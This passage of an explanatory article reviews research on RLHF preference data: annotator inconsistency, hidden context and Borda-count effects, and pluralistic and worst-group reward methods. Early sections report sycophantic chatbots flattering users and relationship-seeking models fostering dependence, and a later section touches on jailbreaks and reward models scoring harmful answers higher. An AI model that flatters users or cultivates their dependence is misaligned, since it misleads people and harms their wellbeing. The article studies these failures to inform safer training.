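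Participants found the sycophantic AI more helpful and understanding than the neutral one throughout, and felt increasingly understood by it as the weeks passed. Yet they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. This measure was exploratory, and participants spent no less time with other people. If the researchers had asked for a verdict on the AI after three weeks, participants would probably still have rated the sycophantic one well.

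In a separate study of 500 people by the same team, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic AI even after briefly trying all three kinds.

These results are compatible with the shop experiment. Information about consequences helps people judge, but time doesn't always provide it. Liang and colleagues' participants changed their minds within minutes because they learned how their purchase had turned out. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had three weeks of experience but no way to learn how their lives would have gone with different advice.

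Some harm also appears too late for any practical trial to detect. Liang and colleagues prove that as hindsight feedback covers a longer period, its possible error in measuring a user's true long-term benefit shrinks exponentially, but this can still be slow. Suppose each week counts for 98 per cent as much as the week before. The first n weeks then account for 1 − 0.98^n of the total, which is 6 per cent after three weeks and 65 per cent after a year. A model could therefore do well for three weeks and still make its users worse off overall.

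Longer trials also produce few judgements. Each conversation in Ibrahim and colleagues' study required at least seven exchanges, so a participant who finished all 12 conversations had read at least 84 replies. A developer couldn't tell from a single judgement at the end which of those replies to change. Such judgements therefore can't easily replace comparisons of single answers in training, but they could still help a developer decide whether to release a finished model, as OpenAI had to in April 2025.

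If a developer did train on these verdicts, the model would learn to do whatever earns approval at the end of a trial, including making people dependent on it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials with 3,534 people, some of whom used AI models designed to seek a relationship with them. Over four weeks, these participants' desire to continue no longer matched how much they enjoyed the conversations, and there was no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. A developer who treated continued use as a sign of long-term satisfaction could mistake such a model for a successful one.

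A user's verdict would also leave out harm to someone else, however much experience she had. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. A user may remain happy for years with advice that persuaded her not to apologise, while the friend who deserved the apology never rates it. In the investment game, by contrast, everyone affected by the sharing rule had a vote.

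## Whether annotators' answers are stable preferences

Some annotators may have no opinion about an answer and rate it only because the task requires a rating. They differ from a user who approves of flattering advice and later regrets it, because she had an opinion when she gave the thumbs-up. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

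The argument draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference while answering, using whatever considerations come to mind. Someone may choose A over B and then give B the higher score. People also choose differently when a doctor describes a 10 per cent death rate as a 90 per cent survival rate.

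Random answers alone do limited damage. Suppose a fifth of annotators always click the left-hand answer, and 70 per cent of the rest prefer answer A to answer B. If the developer puts A on the left half the time, A wins 66 per cent of comparisons instead of 70. Its Bradley-Terry score is then 0.66 above B's instead of 0.85, and the order is still right. If A is always on the left, it wins 76 per cent of comparisons and its score is 1.15 above B's. More data would not correct this error, because every batch would have the same bias.

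### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds. Their examples come from cases in which one person gave different scores, out of 100, to the same answer:

| Kind of response | Example | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference but has to respond | A normal reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
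| Constructed preference: the annotator forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the annotator misread the answer or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference: the annotator has a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85 | Train on it |

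An annotator could reasonably find the neutral reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next. A score of 47 for a reply that only repeats the question suggests that the annotator hadn't read it.

A developer can tell these apart by asking the same question twice, rewording it, swapping the order of the options, or asking several questions about the same value. Genuine preferences should mostly stay consistent across all four tests. Different scores for a repeated item suggest a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. If a choice changes when the options are swapped, the annotator may be taking shortcuts.

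The tests can't always distinguish a non-attitude from a very unstable constructed preference, because both can produce the same scores, so the researchers also had to judge whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. The tests also don't detect an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something the developer didn't intend.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Each participant wrote a prompt and rated up to four models' answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which offered two answers at each later turn. Participants gave 68,371 ratings in total, without guidelines on what makes an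 answer good.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent. But only 65 of the 136 involved identical prompts and answers, and only 44 of those involved answers from the same model. The researchers classified these 44 by hand, 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. They classified only inconsistent pairs, so these counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

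They also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of similar pairs. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 20 per cent. It seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts, which probably includes different answers to the same prompt. If so, an annotator could be counted as inconsistent for scoring a good answer 80 and a poor one 40, even though her preferences were stable.

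Even the 44 identical pairs may not all show that someone's opinion changed over time. A model may write the same short reply to "Hello" twice, and PRISM would then have shown both copies side by side. It would still be odd for an annotator to score them differently, but the annotator might have been confused about why they had to choose.

### Similar requests in PluriHarms

For the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm), which gave 15,000 ratings. They used a language model to write versions of each request that ranged from innocent to clearly dangerous, then selected many borderline ones to study disagreement, which they regard as information about people's values rather than noise.

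No annotator rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar requests, three of which they considered equivalent except for wording. In 16.7 per cent of cases, an annotator's ratings of two equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

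Annotators may not have seen the two reactor requests as equivalent. One asked how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asked how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Annotators rated the first about 15 points more harmful on average, perhaps because it sounds more like sabotage. The ratings of two similar questions about finding security flaws in an app are better evidence of unstable judgement. The averages differed by about a point or less in both this pair and the third, but 22 per cent of annotators gave the two app questions very different ratings.

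In the remaining four pairs, the researchers meant one request to be worse than the other, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to an animal. Their overall count of inconsistencies still includes every difference of 15 points or more, which gives 240 of 673 pairs, or 36 per cent. In about 106 of those 240, the annotator gave the higher rating to the request the researchers considered more harmful. Clear reversals, where the milder request scored over 15 points higher, made up 8 per cent of ratings on these four pairs.

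### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues say that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the PluriHarms requests and moves average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. If so, a developer's choice of annotators could matter as much as the choice of aggregation rule. But this analysis uses a different measure of inconsistency:

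inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings

A theme is a subject such as privacy or self-harm, and each random set contains as many ratings as the theme does. A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across all subjects. The researchers interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

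However, Li and colleagues deliberately made the requests within a theme vary in harmfulness. Suppose two annotators rate five requests about privacy, from how to lock a phone to how to track someone secretly. The first thinks the whole subject is dangerous and gives 90, 90, 85, 90 and 95. The second judges each request on its details and gives 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95. The variances are 10 and 1,170. If random sets of either person's ratings have an average variance of 1,000, their ratios are 0.01 and 1.17. The filter would keep the first annotator and remove the second for distinguishing between the requests.

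The first annotator's average is also much higher, at 90 compared with 50. Ghafouri and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where annotators with lower ratios gave higher harm ratings. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. But the pattern could also arise if some annotators rate almost anything on a sensitive subject as harmful while others make distinctions. The ratio varied much more between themes than between annotators, which suggests that it partly measures how varied the requests in each theme were.

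The two headline numbers also overstate the effect of filtering. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio, and the two halves' average ratings differed by 13.19 points. Removing one half would move the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

To reach verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11 per cent. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half differed on 11 requests. The published 18.6 per cent is probably the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 per cent. Removing a random half of the annotators would also change some verdicts, especially with so many borderline requests, but the researchers don't report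 how many verdicts would change.

A developer who used this filter would probably get a stricter model without learning whose judgement was better. People who think that whether a request is acceptable depends on context would have less influence, even though their views may be stable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown that such filtering improves a reward model. Their evidence shows that some people rate nearly identical material very differently, but it does not show that non-attitudes make up a large part of RLHF data.

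### Clear differences, noisy scores and abstract principles

Ghafouri and colleagues limit their claim to judgements about politics, harm, emotional support and other subjects where annotators have to weigh competing values. They think people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other, and that many RLHF tasks are of this kind.

Both datasets also consist of scores, whereas most RLHF data consists of comparisons. A person who rates the same answer 87 on Monday and 54 on Friday might still prefer it to the alternative on both days. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider makes each person's ratings noisier because using it is more demanding.

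Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested stability more directly in *PRISM-X*. They went back to 530 PRISM participants after almost two years and showed them what they had originally written about how an AI should behave. Ninety-two per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is encouraging, but agreeing with your own earlier statement is easier than writing the same thing again from scratch. Nearly half of the participants also edited their statements, though mostly by no more than about a sentence.

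Their choices between models were less stable. Participants talked to four models at once, then rated and ranked them in the same session. They ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8 per cent of the time. Yet across all participants, the ratings, the rankings and the amounts people said they would pay gave the same order of models. This supports the usual defence of RLHF, that individual inconsistencies largely cancel out in a big enough sample.

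Influences that annotators share don't cancel out. In the same experiment, the odds that a participant chose a model's opening answer rose by 57 per cent for each additional 100 characters of length. Some people may have wanted the extra information, while others may have mistaken length for quality. Asking them again wouldn't reveal which, because both groups would probably choose the longer answer again.

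Asking about principles instead of answers doesn't avoid these problems. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people readily endorse abstract statements they have never thought about, and this could have happened in Anthropic's public vote. They also suggest, without testing it, that people might respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". The researchers consider the two logically equivalent, but a model that withholds an unwelcome fact might satisfy only the second.

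PRISM provides some evidence of a gap between principles and practice. Before talking to any models, participants rated how important it was for an AI to be factual, creative, safe and so on. These ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. Kirk and colleagues note that the conversations, the models or the task design could explain this. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing whether endorsing a principle means anything by making people choose between principles and checking whether their choices predict how they judge concrete cases.

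### Summed reward and regret

Annotators may have stable preferences but report them in a way that the training misinterprets. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. The player loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination. Participants learned these values and then chose between two short paths at a time.

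In their work on video clips, Christiano and colleagues made the usual assumption that people tend to prefer the segment with the higher summed reward. The Bradley-Terry formula uses these sums as its scores.

An alternative is that people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning that its actions fall less far short of the best ones available:

regret = sum over all moves of (best total possible before the move − best total possible after choosing it)

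P(1 over 2) = σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

Both totals in the regret formula include the points for the move itself and assume perfect play afterwards.

Suppose the destination is six moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. Path 1 goes three moves towards it. Path 2 goes three moves in the opposite direction and picks up a coin, which leaves the vehicle nine moves away.

| | Summed reward | Best total still possible, including points so far | Regret |
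| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path 1 | −3 | 44 | 0 |
| Path 2 | −2 | 39 | 5 |

The summed-reward model predicts that people choose path 2 in 73 per cent of cases, while the regret model predicts that they choose path 1 in over 99 per cent. If an annotator chooses path 1 because it leads to the destination, a reward model trained on the assumption that she chose by summed reward may give coins a negative value.

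Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing how people answer instead of changing the formula. In one experiment, they showed participants each path's summed reward or regret next to the path, without telling them to use that number. In both cases, participants' choices moved towards the displayed measure. Developers can't normally do this, because they would already need to know the reward values they are trying to learn.

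In a more practical experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate either regret or summed reward and gave them practice with feedback. With ten people in each group, this also brought choices closer to the intended model. When other participants trained in this game and then judged a different one about a spaceship, training in summed reward carried over, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that the regret calculations tired participants out.

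The simplest change was to the question. Some participants answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect on how well choices fitted the intended model. The effect was small, and each group had nine people. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third way of comparing paths moved people significantly towards comparing them by regret instead.

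### Better measurement or a different question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change only how people express their underlying values, not the values themselves. This is plausible in the game, because the researchers supplied the values. They could also check whether the reward models led to good play. The reward models usually did better after people had been influenced to fit the assumed model of preferences, though teaching people to use summed reward made the results worse in one experiment.

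People who judge a chatbot's advice have no such list of values. Suppose a user has quarrelled with her sister, and one conversation comforts her while another persuades her to apologise. An annotator might choose the first if asked about immediate outcomes and the second if asked about good decision-making. The annotator may care about both comfort and reconciliation, so the developer who writes the question is choosing which of these values the model learns to pursue.

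If annotators are unsure what the question means, and half judge how a path ends while the other half judge how well the driver chose, their answers are hard to interpret together. Telling everyone which to judge still makes the data clearer, provided that the developer has good reason to want that judgement. In the game, participants whom the researchers hadn't tried to influence already chose more in line with regret than with summed reward. So a developer who trains people to use summed reward is asking them to abandon their more natural way of judging for a simpler formula.

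Training annotators also makes it harder to tell whether they have preferences of their own. People who have learned a rule will apply it in much the same way to repeated or reworded questions, so they may pass Ghafouri and colleagues' tests without holding any view about the subject. A developer could test for this by asking the neutral question both before and after the training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers to different questions, because each can provide information that the others lack. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying a ticket may still be a bad decision.

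For now, this matters most for systems that act over many steps, because the different models of choice largely coincide when annotators judge a single chatbot answer. Repeating some questions is useful for either kind of feedback and costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that, for 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent of the items would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. They also recommend letting annotators say that they can't judge, so that people without a preference don't have to invent one.

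## One reward from annotators who apply different criteria

Annotators with stable preferences can still contradict one another if a developer asks them different questions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic deliberately did so. It had crowdworkers chat with a language model and choose between two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help with tasks such as editing a document, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, so that Anthropic could treat the other one as better. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

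The two criteria often conflict, since a refusal can be harmless but useless. Reward models that Anthropic trained mainly on one criterion did much worse than chance at predicting judgements on the other. Models trained on both kinds of comparison still learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when a developer pools such comparisons without giving the reward model the criterion each annotator used. The paper calls this missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but is absent from the training data. Hidden context can also include an annotator's income, a lapse of attention, or how each of Anthropic's workers understood "helpful".

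In Anthropic's data, a reward model could infer the annotator's criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the helpfulness half were innocent and most in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit something harmful. To hide the criterion, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite one. Their experiments therefore show what hidden context can do, but not how much harm it did in Anthropic's own training. Even when GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the original annotator, it agreed with the original label only 63 per cent of the time, though Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators about as often.

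### How pooling becomes a Borda count

One prompt in the study asks what tools someone would need to cut down a stop sign. Consider three hypothetical answers. A lists the tools. B politely declines and explains how to ask the council to move the sign. C declines with an insult. An annotator judging helpfulness might rank them A, B, C, and one judging harmlessness might rank them B, C, A. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators judge helpfulness, 40 per cent judge harmlessness, and the developer pools their comparisons:

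| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B has the highest average win rate, and this average is the Borda count on a scale from 0 to 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks the answers by Borda count, so it puts B first.

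B scores higher than A because of the loss used to train the reward model. Without an extra penalty on large scores, the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted win rates against its rivals add up to the same total as its real win rates. That total is 1.4 for B and 1.2 for A. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival, so the answer with the larger total must have the higher score. In this example, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 above A, and A about 1.2 above C. The reward model then predicts that A beats B 42 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of annotators prefer A. If the starting model wrote all three answers equally often and the penalty for drifting from it were as weak as InstructGPT's, the best policy would give B almost every time.

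The proof assumes that the developer picks pairs uniformly at random, has unlimited comparisons and uses a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models learn from limited data, and their scores for different answers depend on shared parameters. Developers also don't usually sample pairs uniformly, because the candidate answers usually come from a language model that writes some answers more often than others. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) analyses a version of RLHF in which an answer's reward is people's average preference for it over the answers that the starting model tends to write.

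This can change the winner. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and C less than one time in five. Then more than half of the comparisons between different answers are of A with B, and the pooled reward ranks A first. The winner therefore depends on how often annotators see C, an insulting refusal that none of them would choose.

### The case for the compromise and the case for the majority

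No annotator ranks B last. Those who judge helpfulness rank it second, and the others rank it first. B is clearly the best answer for the stop sign, but a developer who followed the majority would train a chatbot to help with vandalism. Koriyama and Liang describe one method that follows the majority, Nash learning from human feedback. It predicts which answer in each pair would win, without scoring each answer separately, and then looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the policy it finds would always give answer A.

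But there would be a strong case for A if the answers were three styles of explanation and 60 per cent of users preferred A to either alternative. B wins only because everyone prefers it to C, which has no bearing on whether they prefer A to B. The 60 per cent could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. The average win rates would then be 60 per cent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this whenever RLHF amounts to a Borda count.

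Deciding properly between A and B requires knowing how strongly people feel, which comparisons don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with a simple example. Suppose that, compared with some alternative, an answer gives half of a population 3 points of benefit and costs the other half 1. The answer is better on average. In a second population, half gain 1 point and half lose 3, so the answer is worse on average. Both populations split 50 to 50 when asked to choose, so no method that uses only their choices can tell them apart.

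The researchers' main example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point each in wasted time when the chatbot includes this information, and the others gain 20 points each. The average gain is 3.2 points, but answers that include the information lose 80 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. It would keep the information in if its training counted how strongly people feel, but the researchers caution that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

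The Borda count can pick the wrong option even when the majority and the average benefit favour the same one. In another of their examples, the first of three options is worth 10 points to 60 per cent of people and nothing to the rest. The second is worth 3 points to 90 per cent and 1 to the rest, and the third is worth 2 to everyone. The first has the highest average value, 6 points against 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers it to each rival. But the second wins 65 per cent of its comparisons on average and the first wins 60 per cent, so the reward model scores the second highest.

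Pooling works well if hidden context is only noise that affects every answer in the same way, such as occasional inattention. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in that case, the scores normally rank answers by their average value.

### Predicting a range of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces each answer's single score with a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model predicts an average μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and assumes that its possible scores follow a bell curve:

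P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

This is the formula from the food donation project, except that the model also learns how widely each answer's scores vary. In another version, the model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. A wide spread suggests that annotators disagree about an answer for reasons missing from the data. This spread would remain even with unlimited comparisons, unlike uncertainty due to a small sample.

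To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, the researchers calculate the proportion of variation in scores that the answers themselves explain:

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within each answer's range)

In the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for comparisons about helpfulness and 0.77 for comparisons about harmlessness, but only 0.53 for the two combined. In the ten-score version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture without using any information about it. But 0.53 came from data with one criterion in the ten-score version and two in the bell-curve version, so a developer with only one mixed dataset would find the number hard to interpret.

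The researchers then tested whether hidden context makes models vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. They collected 187 pairs of answers to such prompts, one safe and one harmful in each pair, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also tried a more cautious score, the first percentile of the predicted range instead of the average, which for a bell curve is about 2.3 standard deviations below the average. This can reverse a ranking. A harmful answer with an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gets a cautious score of −2.0, below the −0.2 of a safe answer with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

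| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, both, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, both, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

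The best cautious version scored the harmful answer higher in 25 cases, compared with 47 for the standard model trained on the same data, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. Both new versions did worse than the standard model when they used average scores, so the improvement came from the caution. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the results show which answers training would reward, not how a finished chatbot would respond.

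A drawback of caution is that it penalises any answer that divides people. Some bereaved users would value a religious reply and others would dislike it, so a cautious reward model might favour a bland one. For harmful requests, a developer may want a single objection to outweigh a lot of approval, but this is a poor general rule for advice or conversation.

A developer that knows which criterion each annotator used, as Anthropic did, can train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide openly how to combine them. Distributional preference learning is more useful when nobody recorded the criterion or when annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

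### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

Other methods try to represent the people who disagree. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate reward model for each group of annotators, then trains one policy to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. The developer doesn't need to know which group each person belongs to, but must know who made each comparison and decide how many groups to look for. The software assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts her choices, retrains each model on its annotators' choices, and repeats. During reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward at each step and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward.

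The researchers first showed that a single reward model can serve a minority badly. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70 per cent of the second group's choices. Accuracy for that group fell to 49 per cent when the first group was twice as large, and to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large.

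They then compared the trained policies with the original model on 50 prompts, with GPT-4 judging on behalf of each group. With a ten-to-one majority, the policy trained on a single reward won 55 per cent of comparisons for the majority and 45 per cent for the minority. The MaxMin policy won 57.5 per cent for the majority and 60 per cent for the minority. The majority apparently lost nothing, but these groups' wishes may have been easy to combine. In a smaller experiment, for example, a film review could satisfy both groups, because one wanted positive reviews and the other wanted short ones.

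The stop sign is a harder case. Suppose an answer gets 2 points for ranking first on a criterion, 1 for ranking second and 0 for ranking last. Always giving B scores 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. Giving A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time averages 4/3 on each, and no policy can raise the lower of the two averages above that. This might be a fair compromise if the answers differed only in style, but people who object to vandalism don't want the chatbot to list the tools a third of the time.

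The result would be the same if 99 per cent of annotators judged helpfulness, because the calculation does not use group size. *MPO* (2025) explains the method as a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, using the weights least favourable to the policy. Here the weights are two-thirds for helpfulness and one-third for harmlessness. This protects small minorities like those that could be exploited under a vote total in the investment game, but it also lets a tiny group with unusual demands determine what everyone gets.

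The developer also needs a common scale for the groups' scores. Adding ten points to every score in one group's reward model doesn't change its predictions, but it could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off.

### Answers in proportion to support

A developer could instead have a chatbot give each answer as often as people rank it first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that attempts this without knowing who made any comparison. People choose their favourite answer over every rival, so the share who favour an answer can't exceed its lowest win rate. In the stop sign example, the lowest win rates are 60 per cent for A, 40 for B and 0 for C. The method makes each answer's probability proportional to this limit, so the chatbot gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent.

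These happen to be the exact shares, but shares can't always be worked out from win rates. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers ABC and half CBA, while half of another ranks them BAC and half CAB. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both populations, although the favourites are A and C in the first and B and C in the second. The method gives each answer a third of the time in both cases, so the people who favour C, half of each population, get two-thirds of their proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method that uses only win rates can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, which is one-fifth for ten answers.

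Proportionality also means giving people less popular answers more often. The researchers tested this on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. Standard RLHF chose films that won 78 per cent of comparisons with a random film, but it gave some films no chance even though they had supporters. The proportional method's choices won 60 per cent, but every film that someone ranked first got at least 49 per cent of its proportional share. A setting in the method lets developers trade popularity against proportionality. By misreporting its preferences, a group could raise its favourite film's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, but by less than 0.1 points under the proportional method with a slight tilt towards more popular films.

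The differences were smaller when the researchers trained a language model using simulated annotators with different tastes in style. The worst-served group got 50 per cent of its proportional share, compared with 38 per cent under DPO, and the win rate against the original model was 84.0 per cent, compared with 84.8 per cent under DPO. For preferences about the level of expertise in an answer, the worst-served group got 14 per cent of its share, compared with 13 per cent under DPO. The researchers say that measuring proportionality in language models is an open problem, partly because another model had to classify the answers.

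### Several reward models with different views

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement with a small collection of weighted reward models. For any two answers, the total weight of the models that score the first higher should match the proportion of annotators who prefer it. In the stop sign example, two models would match the annotators perfectly: one with a weight of 0.6 that ranks the answers ABC, and one with a weight of 0.4 that ranks them BCA.

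The developer needs to know how annotators' opinions divide on individual pairs of answers, but not who the annotators are. The Community Alignment dataset shows these divisions for many requests, but InstructGPT's data mostly doesn't.

Halpern and colleagues measure error by squaring the difference between the two proportions and averaging over pairs. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer an answer and models with 60 per cent of the weight agree, the error on that pair is 0.01. Halving the permitted average error only doubles the number of models needed, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfect match can be computationally intractable even for a single prompt, so the researchers add models one at a time and train each to correct the remaining error. In their experiments, these collections matched how annotators were split better than any single reward model could.

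Many different collections of models can match the same data, so a model need not correspond to any real group. One model might combine one group's views on religion with another's on politics. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove models with extreme views without losing much accuracy, but the developers must then decide whose views are too extreme to represent.

The developer then trains a policy on each reward model. It could show users several answers, merge the answers into one, let each user choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. If hundreds of bakeries asked for a name, random choice would give them different names, which pooled training tends not to do. But a user who asked the same question twice could get answers that reflect different values.

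### A model for each user

Personalisation goes further by fitting a model to each user's preferences. The developer must identify each user and either collect many of their comparisons or assume that their tastes resemble other people's in a few predictable ways. The food donation project needed few answers per person because its models used only a handful of factors, but a chatbot's answers vary in far more ways. Halpern and colleagues note that methods for personalising language models sometimes rely on strong assumptions to make this manageable. They prefer a small collection of models, partly because highly personalised ones could reinforce users' biases and create echo chambers.

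Separate models avoid a compromise between users who want different levels of detail or formality. But people who like flattery could get more of it, as GPT-4o's users did in April 2025. Other people affected by a model's answers would also have no say in its training. For example, someone who wants to cut down a stop sign would prefer the list of tools, even though drivers rely on the sign.

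## How far a pooled reward departs from what a population wants

Most developers still train one model for everyone, so it matters how much people lose when all their comparisons go into a single reward. Researchers measure this loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, while a distortion of 5 means that for some population it delivers only a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

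Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate this for RLHF when users disagree. They assume that each user gives every answer a utility u between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers by her own Bradley-Terry model:

P(she picks A over B) = σ(β × (u_A − u_B))

Here β again measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more, not the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

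### Two groups of college applicants

In the college admissions example, an answer that mentions the Pell Grant is worth 1 on the new scale to the 20 per cent of users from low-income families and 0 to everyone else. A shorter answer that omits the grant is worth 0.05 to the richer 80 per cent and 0 to low-income users. The average values are 0.2 and 0.04, so a chatbot that always omits the grant has a distortion of 0.2/0.04 = 5 for this population.

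Whether the comparisons lead to that outcome depends on β:

| β | Richer users' choices that favour the shorter answer | All comparisons won by the answer with the grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 56% | 55% |
| 10 | 62% | 50.2% |
| 20 | 73% | 42% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 20% |

With only two answers and no limit on drift, RLHF picks whichever wins more comparisons. It therefore keeps the grant when β is 5 or 10 but drops it when β is 20, so more reliable annotators produce a worse chatbot. Annotators who can make mistakes make more of them when they care less, so their choices reflect how strongly they feel. The richer users barely care which answer they get and choose almost at random, while low-income users almost always choose the grant.

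A vote between two chatbots that differ only in whether they mention the grant would have the same problem. If the chatbots differed in several ways, each voter could give more weight to what she cared about most, as Ana might have done with questions about health. But her ballot wouldn't show whether the grant matters more to her than brevity does to someone else.

### What the comparisons can't reveal

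When β is 10, the two answers almost tie, although one is worth five times as much on average. Now suppose there are 100 versions of the shorter answer, all equally good, and one answer with the grant. Every pair splits about 50 to 50, so the comparisons barely distinguish the most valuable answer from the other 100. Gölz and colleagues use populations like this, with exact ties, to prove that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

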